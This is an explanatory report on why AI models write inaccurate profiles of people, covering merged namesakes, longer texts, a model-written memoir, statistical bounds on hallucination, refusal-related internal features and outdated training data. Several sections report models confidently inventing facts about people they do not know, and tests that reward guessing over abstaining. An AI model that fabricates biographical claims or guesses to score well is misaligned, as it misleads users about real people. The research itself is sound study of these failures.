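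Among computer science professors, those with typically male names scored 8.5 points higher than those with typically female names. Smaller groups of researchers showed a gap in the same direction, but it was not reliable. The gaps were larger for actors (21 points) and athletes (27 points). Li and Shi attribute these larger gaps to real differences in fame between the men and women in their sample. They also warn that the judge model may share the biases of the models it grades.

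Two other studies looked at the names that models produce by mistake. *NameBERT* (2026) used 1,041 SimpleQA questions whose answer is a person's name. GPT-4o's accuracy varied considerably with the origin of the correct name and was not highest for English names. Its wrong answers had much the same mix of origins as the correct ones, so it was not systematically replacing, say, Japanese names with English ones. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) examined academic papers that models credited to the wrong people. Chinese names made up 16.2 percent of the authors in its data and 17.3 percent of the false credits. When it counted each distinct name only once, English and other Western names were overrepresented by a factor of about 1.5.

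These studies are weak evidence about profiles, because none of them compares the factual precision of whole profiles of equally well-documented men and women, or of equally well-documented Western and non-Western figures. A model that recognises fewer women or fewer Indian professors can write less about them from what it knows, but we don't know whether it then invents more or just writes shorter profiles.

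### Two people in one profile

A shared name can make a profile wrong even when the model invents nothing. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. For each name, they fetched five short Wikipedia passages and told a model to write a biography from those passages alone. Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man in American football. No such person existed, but the biography has a FActScore of 100 percent because Wikipedia supports each of its claims.

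The fault lies in checking each claim separately against the whole of Wikipedia. Chiang and Lee therefore changed the procedure and called the result D-FActScore, with the D for "disambiguation". The checker first reads the profile as an uninformed reader would and puts claims into the same group if they seem to be about the same person. The checker then finds the one real person who best matches each group, and accepts a claim only if that person's page supports it. If a profile has *n* claims in *k* groups, and *s*ᵢ is the number of claims in group *i* that pass, then

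D-FActScore = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ) / *n*

In an imaginary example, a chemist and a cyclist are both called Anna Weber, and a model combines them in one profile: "Anna Weber, born in Graz in 1985, is a chemist at the University of Vienna. She rode for Austria at the 2012 Olympics and won the national road title in 2014."

| Claim | On the chemist's page | On the cyclist's page |
|---|---|---|
| Born in Graz | Yes | No |
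| Born in 1985 | Yes | No |
| Is a chemist | Yes | No |
| Works at the University of Vienna | Yes | No |
| Rode at the 2012 Olympics | No | Yes |
| Won the national road title in 2014 | No | Yes |

Each claim appears on one of the two pages, so FActScore is 6/6, or 100 percent. A reader would take the text to be about one woman, so all six claims form one group. The chemist's page is the better match and supports four of them, so D-FActScore is 4/6, or 67 percent. If the second sentence began "A different Anna Weber rode for Austria", there would be two groups. The chemist's page would support all four claims in the first group and the cyclist's page both claims in the second, so D-FActScore would be (4 + 2)/6, or 100 percent.

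Three annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models. They also counted how many people each biography appeared to describe and how many people it actually drew on.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
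| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on the first measure but lower on the second. It copied sentences accurately from the passages, so each claim was true, but it combined facts about different people into one biography. ChatGPT usually wrote that several people shared the name and described them in turn. A Llama model five times the size did only slightly better than the small one in Chiang and Lee's automatic scoring.

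These models date from 2023, and there are no comparable figures for current ones. Ashley MacIsaac's cancelled concert in December 2025 shows that the fault persists. D-FActScore too weights every claim equally, so an error that serious would count no more than a minor one.

The measure also doesn't account for whether the profile is about the person the user had in mind. A flawless biography of the chemist scores 100 percent even if the user wanted the cyclist. Which namesake the model will choose is hard to predict. When the passages covered several people and the model wrote about only one, that person had the most-viewed page in only 45 to 55 percent of cases. Adding a profession or birth year to the request is an easy precaution.

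### Longer profiles

Asking for more text lowers precision. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of the 183 people from the FActScore test at five lengths, changing only the requested word count. An automatic checker compared each claim with Wikipedia and, if it found no support there, with Google results. It agreed with the majority of three human checkers on 89 percent of claims.

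Precision was 94.5 percent at 100 words, 92.2 percent at 200 and 90.5 percent at 500. These figures understate how much less accurate the added text is, because the longer profiles still include the easy facts. If claims are spread evenly through the text, about 10.5 percent of those in the extra 400 words are wrong, nearly twice the rate in the 100-word version, and a 500-word profile contains almost nine times as many errors as a 100-word one. For 140 subjects that were not people, such as a virus, precision fell only from 98.1 to 96.9 percent.

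Min and colleagues noticed that later claims in a biography were less accurate. They suggested that early errors might lead to later ones, or that the later facts might be rarer. Zhao and colleagues tested both explanations and a third possibility, that models become less accurate as they have more text to take into account.

To test whether errors spread, the researchers first looked at the order in which they occurred. A claim was slightly more likely to be wrong if the one just before it was wrong (a correlation of about 0.1), but the effect went no further. The researchers also planted errors in the opening sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let GPT-4o continue. Precision in the second sentence fell by only half a point, from 92.0 to 91.5 percent, and precision over everything after the first sentence was marginally higher than without the planted errors.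 This is good evidence that slips such as a wrong date do little to cause further errors, since little else in a biography depends on them. An opening that gives the wrong profession, or describes someone else with the same name, could cause more errors because the rest of the text has to fit it.

In the test of text length, GPT-4o first wrote about a person's early life or personal life, at various lengths, and then always wrote 200 words about their career. Precision in the career section stayed between 92 and 93 percent regardless of how much text came before it.

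That left the possibility that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then runs short. Zhao and colleagues compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words divided between two, and arranged the requests so that both versions covered the same topics equally. For early life and career, precision was 86.0 percent with one topic at a time and 88.3 percent with two. For early life and personal life, it was 82.5 and 85.4 percent. Since the total length was the same, the difference must come from how much the model had to write about each topic. In one example, a 100-word profile of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru correctly dated the start of his term as a chief justice to February 2010, but the 200-word version gave the year as 2009.

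The same experiments suggest that subject matter affects accuracy more than length does. Career sections of 200 words were about 92.5 percent right, while sections of that length on early life and personal life averaged 85.4 percent. Childhood and family are thinly documented even for people with well-documented careers. All these results come from one model, GPT-4o, and newer models may write more before they begin to run short of facts.

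### A model-written memoir

Autobiography is an extreme case of both problems, because it requires a lot of text about private life. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) describes a book of 366 daily entries about the life of its author, Heather Renze, an early employee of the software company Evernote. She drafted it in 2025 with several OpenAI models in ChatGPT. Each entry is about 540 words long and is built around a scene from her past, told in the first person. According to the surviving records, the models received a template, two example days with some personal facts, and a quotation for each day, but not her memoirs or other papers.

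In July 2026, before an edition of the book came out, a language model acting as auditor checked the central scene of every entry against two memoirs, a large body of her writing and talks, and other records. Renze settled four disputed points in person.

| Verdict | Meaning | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The record confirms the scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | Real people or places, invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
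| Unverified | Nothing in the record to tie the scene to | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The record shows that a claim is false | 19 | 5.2% |

Together, the last three groups make up the 96.7 percent of days that failed. That is not the share of false days. The records prove only 5.2 percent wrong, and some of the unverified scenes may have happened without anyone writing them down. It can't be set beside the error rates for biographies either, since an entry full of true statements still fails if nothing confirms its main scene. The false claims included children Renze doesn't have, ocean voyages she never made and a car crash in adulthood. (Her real accident happened when she was a teenager.)

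Since a model did the grading, Renze had two other models each grade a sample of 60 days. They agreed with the original grader on whether a day passed in 95 and 98 percent of cases, but much less often on the kind of failure. The headline figure therefore depends less on which model grades than the split between "weak" and "unverified" does. But the models could agree and still be wrong, and the study covers only one person's life.

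Renze then repeated the exercise on 60 of the days with two models from 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. Given only the template and quotations, neither produced a scene that the raters could verify. When GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from the records, with instructions to use only confirmed material and to indicate where information was missing, 10 of its 60 scenes passed.

First-person narrative is harder than an encyclopaedic profile because it needs the place, conversation and feeling of a remembered scene, which often no document records. A profile consists of offices, dates and works, which somebody has usually published. The models had almost no reliable facts about Renze, and the format gave them little room to leave things out because each entry was built around an anecdote.

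Checking is also harder. For 114 of the 366 days, the auditor found no independent source, and a stranger without access to Renze's manuscripts and notes would have found even less. One entry has her working 80-hour weeks at Evernote. The job is well documented but the hours appear nowhere, so the raters disagreed about whether the scene had any basis in the record.

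## Why do models invent facts about people?

A model learns to write by predicting text, but many facts about people follow no pattern, so it can't work out the ones it hasn't read. As it learns to recall the people in its training text, it also begins to give confident answers about people who aren't in that text. Later training teaches it to decline some questions, but whether it declines depends partly on how familiar the name is, and a model can recognize a name without having learned the fact it needs. Developers could train models to decline more often, but most of the tests they use to compare models give no credit for declining.

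### Birthdays and the once-seen share

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title for his doctoral dissertation and a wrong year. Only ChatGPT named the right university.

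The explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict a large body of text. This produces a base model, which can only continue text until post-training turns it into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. A model can learn spelling rules from examples and apply them to new words, but birthdays don't follow such rules. If someone's birthday is missing from the training text, the model can't work it out from the rest, so a base model completing "She was born on" can only guess a plausible date.

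The proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Any language model can do the second task: look up the probability it gives to an answer, and accept the answer if the probability is above a threshold. The test for this judge consists half of true answers and half of false ones picked at random. If *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, *v* is the largest number of acceptable ones, and the threshold is 1/*w*, then

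error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − *v*/*w* − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the answers it would accept and how often those answers occur in the training text. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30 percent of the days forecast to have a 30 percent chance of rain. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could predict the text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

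If a birthday is missing from the training text, a calibrated model gives each date a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Since 1/365 is below that, the judge rejects every date, including the true one. It is therefore right about all the false answers and wrong about all the true ones, an error rate of one half. There are two acceptable answers, the true date and "I don't know", so with δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 percent, when the model writes an answer. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7 percent.

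A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, and that goes back to Alan Turing, can be used to estimate how often a model faces such a gap. It uses the birthdays that appear exactly once in a collection of text, since the missing ones can't be counted. Suppose that 20 percent of the birthday statements in the collection are about people whose birthday appears only once. If a statement is removed at random, there is a 20 percent chance that the rest of the collection contains nothing about that person's birthday. The next statement added therefore has about a 20 percent chance of being about someone whose birthday is not already in the collection.

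Let *u* be this once-seen share and *N* the number of training examples. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ *u* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

If *u* is 20 percent (an illustrative figure, not a measurement of real training text), *N* is 100 million and δ is zero, the lower bound is 20 − 0.5 − 1.5, or 18 percent. With only a million examples, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the bound falls to 7.7 percent. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can get close to the bound. With 100 million examples, its error rate need not exceed about 20.1 percent.

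The bound uses the number of facts that appear only once in the training data because that number indicates how many facts don't appear there at all. It doesn't imply that models get the facts that appear once wrong, and a model may recall those perfectly.

The bound assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each answer can be written in only one way. Dropping either assumption would tend to raise the error rate. The bound also assumes that the true answers are random and unrelated to one another. This is about right for birthdays but not for nationalities or professions, which a model can often guess from a name or from the rest of a biography. This fits the errors that Monperrus found in biographies models wrote about him, which had his birth year and doctoral university wrong but generally not his profession.

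The bound also assumes that people ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. A user who asks only about heads of government will see far fewer invented facts than the bound implies, and one who asks about town councillors will see far more. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same point with capital cities in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument published in *Nature*. Models rarely get capitals wrong because every capital appears many times in the training text.

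Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction in simulations. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen only once in training. When they deliberately made a model less calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 percent of the total, the hallucination rate fell by half in some cases. Both results agree with the formula, in which a larger δ permits a lower error rate.

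Training on more text can help by leaving fewer gaps, but it doesn't make a model's new statements true. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of the bound that weakened as the training text grew, unless they added a further assumption. This left open the possibility that a large enough collection would end invention. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove without the extra assumption that it would not. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training text, and show that a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated.

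Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is too pessimistic for profiles, because a model that has read about someone's years in the Scottish Parliament can correctly add that she is a politician, even if no document describes her as one.

### What happens while a model learns

The statistical argument applies however a model learns. To study how models learn facts, researchers have to control every appearance of a fact in the training text, so they invent the people. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) introduced this method in *Physics of Language Models*. They generated 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work, and used stock sentences to turn these details into short biographies.

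In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li report that a model correctly answered 96.6 percent of questions about the six facts when its training text had several biographies of each person, with different wording and sentence order. With a single biography of each person, the figure was 9.7 percent. A model can thus learn to reproduce a text without being able to use the facts in it. Many minor public figures have one official biography that event organisers and publishers copy word for word. If real training works the same way, those copies may add little to what a model can state about these people, and the birthday bound, which covers only missing facts, understates the problem.

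Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, adapted these biographies to follow a model throughout its training. One person in them, James Frida Zhu, comes from Shanghai, has a degree in statistics from Erasmus University in Rotterdam, works for Global Dynamics and lives in Cairo. The researchers trained small models, with 44 million parameters by default, and never showed them the same biography twice. For each person, they also held some sentence patterns out of training and used them for testing, so a model couldn't score well by repeating memorised sentences.

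The model learned in three phases. It first learned what the answers look like in general, such as which cities occur as birthplaces and how often. Its performance then stopped improving for a long time, at exactly the level of an ideal model that knows these overall frequencies but nothing about any individual. It began to connect particular people with particular facts only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

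Zucchet and colleagues found that during the plateau, the model was learning attention patterns, the settings that determine which earlier words it draws on. To complete "James Frida Zhu is a native of", a model has to use the name, but early in training it relied mostly on the words "is a native of", which indicate only that a city comes next. When the researchers trained a new model with attention patterns taken from a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared.

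A model that had learned only how common different biographical details are in general would write plausible biographies with the wrong details. The errors about Monperrus look much like this, since Lille and Bordeaux are reasonable guesses for where a French computer scientist earned a doctorate. Large commercial models have learned far more than this about famous people, but for a little-known person they may have only these general frequencies to draw on.

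Zucchet and colleagues tested the models on people who weren't in the training text. During the plateau, the models spread their probability over the possible answers in the right proportions. As soon as they began to recall people from the training text, they also began to favour particular wrong answers about people who weren't in it. They were less confident about these people than about those in the training text, but still more confident than was justified.

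This is worse than the birthday bound requires. A calibrated model without the relevant fact would have to guess, but it would give each birthday a probability of 1/365, which would show that it was guessing. The models in this experiment gave their guesses some of the confidence they would give a remembered fact. That need not contradict the finding that base models are well calibrated, since calibration is an average over the kind of text a model was trained on, and people who never appear in that text don't affect the average.

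The experiments also help explain the gap between famous and obscure people. When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, because the model learned from the frequent people where to look. But the model then took longer to learn about the rare people.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts, can teach a model about new people but can also damage its recall of people it already knows. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new fictitious people. Within the first few hundred steps, its recall of the people it had learned about earlier collapsed, while it had learned hardly anything about the new ones. The loss was worse when more new people were added at once. With longer training, the model did learn the new facts. Mixing old biographies into the new material restored part of what was lost but didn't prevent the initial collapse.

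The attention patterns stayed almost unchanged, so the model was still attending to the right parts of the text. The damage was probably in the feed-forward layers, which store the associations between names and facts. The researchers reproduced the behaviour in a very simple network without attention. They see this as one reason developers seldom use fine-tuning to add knowledge. These models were tiny and trained only on biographies, so the size of the loss may be quite different in a commercial model.

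More capable models don't necessarily invent less when they lack a fact. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) asked models to complete lists about made-up people, such as 25 manga drawn by the nonexistent artist Haru Tanemura. In the Pythia family of base models, about 15 percent of answers were invented for models with fewer than a billion parameters, and over 30 percent for larger ones. The smaller models mostly repeated themselves instead, which a reader notices at once. None of the Pythia models abstained. These are old models that weren't trained as assistants, so the results show how models behave when they haven't been taught to decline.

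### Familiar names

Assistants often decline to answer when they don't know about a person, so post-training must be able to link missing knowledge to refusal. Researchers have found part of this link by looking for features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to recognisable ideas.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They used a second network to break the model's activity into features, and looked for features that were active for only one of the two groups.

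One feature in Gemma 2 responds to known names of every type, such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. Another responds to unknown names, such as the invented player Wilson Brown, the film title *20 Angry Men* and even the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect the model's answers by changing the features' strength and asking 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest Gemma model refuse almost every time, and removing it sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, though on average it reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the two larger models they tested, so the results may not fully apply to today's much larger models.

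The features came from the base model, before any training as an assistant, so pretraining alone produces a signal for unfamiliar names. Post-training seems to use that signal. The signal also affects recall, because a strong "unknown" feature reduces the attention that the fact-retrieving parts of the network normally give to that name.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refuses by default. Features that lead to an apology are active at the start of every chat, and a familiar name or topic suppresses them. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name suppresses the apology and the model answers "Basketball". The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar, so the model apologises. When researchers artificially activate the features for familiar names, the model names a sport for Batkin, apparently at random.

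This arrangement fails when a name is familiar but the fact is missing. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous AI paper that he didn't write. His name had activated some of the features for familiar names, weakly but enough to suppress the apology. Suppressing those features eventually made the model refuse. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model replied that it couldn't name a paper.

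The account is incomplete. The artificial changes had to be much larger than natural activity, and activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

Even so, the Karpathy error illustrates how profiles go wrong. A familiar name suppresses the model's refusal to answer questions about that person in general, but a profile needs dozens of separate facts. The training data may well contain enough about Monperrus for a model to identify him as a software researcher, but not enough for it to give his birth year. A common name may have the same effect because it appears often in the training data, though attached to other people. That would fit Li and Shi's finding that the most extreme inventions were about little-known researchers with common names, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

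Whether a model invents a fact depends on the kind of fact as well as the name. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) describes a test with 15 kinds of question about things that don't exist, such as which constellation the made-up star Bolo-03459 belongs to, so the right response is always to decline. Some relations between subjects and answers are close to linear, which means that roughly the same simple calculation leads from any subject to its answer. That calculation also gives a result for an unknown subject. The more linear the relation, the more often models invented an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 in four models.

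*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test, using questions about scientists, whose results suggest that errors come from learned associations between particular people and particular institutions, awards or fields, rather than from a general preference for famous names. These associations can override the detail in the question that should decide the answer. Karpathy's association with deep learning could have led a model to the ImageNet paper in this way. If models had a general preference for fame, they should have made more errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, but they made fewer: the rate for one GPT setting was 8.2 percent in those cases and 13.5 percent in the others, and for one Claude setting 17.4 and 34.2 percent.

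Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured whether ten open models from five families were closer to answering or abstaining. Just before a model wrote its first word, they took its score for the most likely word that would begin an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely word that would begin an admission of ignorance. A positive difference predicts that the model will answer, and a negative one that it will abstain. These predictions were correct in 97.6 percent of cases.

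The models partly distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the difference was higher for the answerable question 81 percent of the time on average. But the difference was still positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, so the models answered them anyway. That share ranged from 11 percent for the best model to 41 percent for the worst.

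Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to about 5 percent of each model's components. Those that promote answering act in the earlier layers, where their effect accumulates, and those that promote abstaining act later and often fail to reverse it. Making the answering components ten times stronger almost eliminated unnecessary refusals, but making the abstaining components even a thousand times stronger hardly reduced the number of unwarranted answers.

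This differs from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusal comes first and familiarity has to overcome it. The order may depend on the model or on the questions. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that nobody can answer and reading exercises with the relevant passage missing, and none of these is a request for a profile. Both accounts do agree that a model can register its ignorance and still answer. (Whether outsiders can read such signals well enough to detect errors is a separate question.)

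### Why guessing pays

Post-training could make models more likely to abstain, and for some models it evidently does. Among the models that Li and Shi tested, one group often replied "unknown" for obscure names, while another always wrote a confident biography.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way in which developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

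*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Abstaining scores 0, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever *p*, the probability that the guess is right, is above zero. On a thousand unknown birthdays, a model that always guessed would get about three right and 997 wrong, and would rank above a model that always answered "I don't know."

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*. Abstaining always scores 0, so answering is better only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The table applies this to a blind guess at a birthday and to an answer that is 60 percent likely to be right.

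| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Expected score, birthday guess | Expected score, 60% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.003 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.99 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.99 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.97 | −3.0 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty for the 75 percent threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* version.)

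Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests, including exams in science and mathematics and a test of software repairs. Nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer with invented details. They argue that a separate test for hallucination can't do much to offset this as long as the main tests reward guessing.

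In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested the effect on four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA and a simple safeguard, in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors in every model but also lowered the share of correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

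They then stated the scoring rules in each question, with penalties equivalent to 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. The safeguard now improved every model's score at every penalty. When there was no penalty, the rules required the model always to answer, so the safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. They propose adding such rules to existing tests so that a model can guess when errors are harmless and abstain when they aren't.

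The arithmetic is correct, and the survey of tests supports the claim that the usual scores reward guessing, but it is less certain that those scores are the main reason models guess. The experiment shows that the scoring can make a useful safeguard look bad, but it can't show what developers would have built under other rules. Developers also choose which scores to pursue. They all face much the same public tests, yet in Artificial Analysis' recent results their models guessed on anywhere from 4 percent to 59 percent of the questions they couldn't answer correctly. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and their explanation puts most of the responsibility on the tests and less on the companies that train for them.

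The argument also fits quizzes better than profiles, because a model writing a profile can abstain by leaving a fact out. Training then rewards guessing only if the people or models who grade biographies prefer more detailed ones. That seems likely, but the evidence on quizzes doesn't establish it.

### Does a model have to invent?

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that language models must invent facts, which other writers have defended and the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* seems to support. Their counterexample is a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does calculations with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never invents anything.

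The theorem applies to calibrated models, which write each kind of statement about as often as their training text does. If the text normally gives a birthday after "She was born on", a calibrated base model has to give one too, whether or not it has learned the right one. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because the bound already allows for them. Post-training can remove it, because it rewards a model for something other than matching the text. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and noticeably less so afterwards.

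Das and Srivastava's result also doesn't cover a model that abstains whenever it would have to make up a statement, because the result applies only to models that produce statements they haven't seen.

In practice, current models often answer when they should abstain. In the *Nature* experiment, the four models abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher. But without the safeguard, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have scored better by never answering.

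A model that leaves out doubtful claims will also leave out some true ones. Suppose a model could write 30 claims about someone, and correctly estimates that 24 of them each have a 99 percent chance of being true and the other six each have a 50 percent chance. A profile with all 30 would contain 3.24 errors on average. Leaving out the six doubtful claims lowers that to 0.24, but also removes an average of three true ones. If the model wrongly assigns a 99 percent chance to all 30, its estimates give no reason to leave any out.

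## Why do profiles go out of date?

A model can learn a fact correctly and still be wrong about it a year later, because people change jobs, marry and die while the model's weights stay the same. Its knowledge can extend no later than its training cut-off, but many of the pages it learned from are years older, so a profile can list as current an office that the person had left well before training ended.

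### The effective cut-off

Suppose a minister held one office for eight years and moved to another six months before the cut-off. If websites published pages about her at a steady rate, the training text has 16 pages placing her in the old office for every page placing her in the new one. Web crawls, the bulk copies of web pages that supply much of the training text, add to the imbalance because they also pick up old pages. A crawl from 2023 contains many copies of Wikipedia articles as they stood in 2016.

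Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the effective cut-off to measure this. It is the date of the version of a source that a model matches best, and one model can have different effective cut-offs for different sources. For Wikipedia, they took about 5,000 of the most-edited pages and collected one version of each per month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured each model's perplexity, or how badly it predicts a text, on the opening of every version. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gives to the *n* tokens that actually come next,

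perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Perplexity is 1 when a model predicts perfectly and 10 when it gives every correct token a probability of one tenth. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cut-off.

Three older models had an effective cut-off of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in their training text. RedPajama, a newer open model, was trained on a copy dated March 2023, but its effective cut-off was in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's training text and found that over 80 percent of the Wikipedia pages were versions from before 2023.

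Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. The makers of the Falcon models removed every page on wikipedia.org from their web collection, but copies of the articles on other sites stayed in. The number of copies seems to affect a model's effective cut-off. The training text of the standard Pythia model includes the March 2020 Wikipedia three times. A second version, trained without the repeats, had an earlier effective cut-off because old copies from the web made up more of its training text.

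By this measure, the gap is still large in later models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose training text ends in December 2023, and got an estimated cut-off of May 2019. The paper also introduced a verb test, which gave models the words "In 2019 there", with the year varied from 1950 to 2050, and found the first year for which "is", "are" or "will" was a more likely next word than "was" or "were". For Llama 3.1 8B, that year was 2022. Across 13 models, the verb test missed the true cut-off by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity test.

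These results are compatible if the verb test shows how recent the latest training text is and perplexity shows which version of Wikipedia is most common in it. Perplexity is probably more relevant to profiles, since a page from 2019 gives the job that someone held in 2019. But neither test measures how many facts are out of date. The perplexity curves also often have no sharp minimum, so an effective cut-off is better treated as a range than a date.

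Research on medical knowledge supports the same explanation. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that models knew recent guidelines less well than older ones and that the training cut-off alone did not explain the decline. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) found that the OLMo models' open training text contains more copies of earlier medical reviews than of later ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model's real cut-off may also fall up to a few months after the date its developer states.

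### Three ways to be outdated

An outdated claim can have three causes, and a few extra questions to the model can help to tell them apart.

| Cause | Example | What a further question brings out |
|---|---|---|
| The model never saw the change | The minister resigned after the cut-off | No wording produces the successor's name, except by a guess |
| The model saw the change but states the older fact | The successor took office two years before the cut-off | The successor's name appears once the question includes a date |
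| The model assumes the wrong date | A fixed term ended on schedule, but the profile treats it as still running | The model gives an earlier year as the present one |

If a public figure changes office after a model's training ends, nothing prompts the model to decline when it writes her profile, because it still has an answer that was correct when training ended. By contrast, *TiEBe* (2025), a test on world events, found that most models refused far more often on events from 2023 to 2025, where accuracy also dropped in line with the models' cut-offs.

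The causes can also combine. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 2 who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, and it named Thomas Tuchel. The model's training text ends in September 2022, so it could not have included Luis Enrique's arrival in 2023. But Tuchel had left at the end of 2020, and the club had appointed two other coaches before the cut-off.

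Some wrong answers about a post that has changed holders are invented rather than outdated. Asked about the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, the same model named Slaven Bilić, who is not in the club's list of coaches. Elbadry and colleagues count that as an invention. A checker needs the full list of past holders to tell an outdated name from an invented one.

### Tests of changing facts about people

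*DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) asked 24 models for 130 facts of this kind: the leaders of 47 large economies, the teams of 28 star athletes and the heads of 23 big organisations. It compared the answers with Wikidata, which lists former holders with their dates. The table gives the results for five of the models.

| Model | Current | Outdated | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 26% | 42% | 32% |
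| GPT-3 (2020) | 42% | 47% | 12% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (2024) | 76% | 14% | 10% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 80% | 13% | 7% |

All five models gave more outdated names than unrelated ones, so for prominent posts, outdated information was a more common problem than invention. The scores also overstate how often a single answer would be current, because Mousavi and colleagues asked each question in three wordings and counted the fact as current if any of the three answers was.

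Wikidata can be out of date too. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes an audit of questions about obscure Wikidata entries, in which about 75 percent of the listed company headquarters were out of date. Volunteers surely update a prime minister's entry more quickly, but the entry used as a reference for a provincial official may be as old as the model's knowledge.

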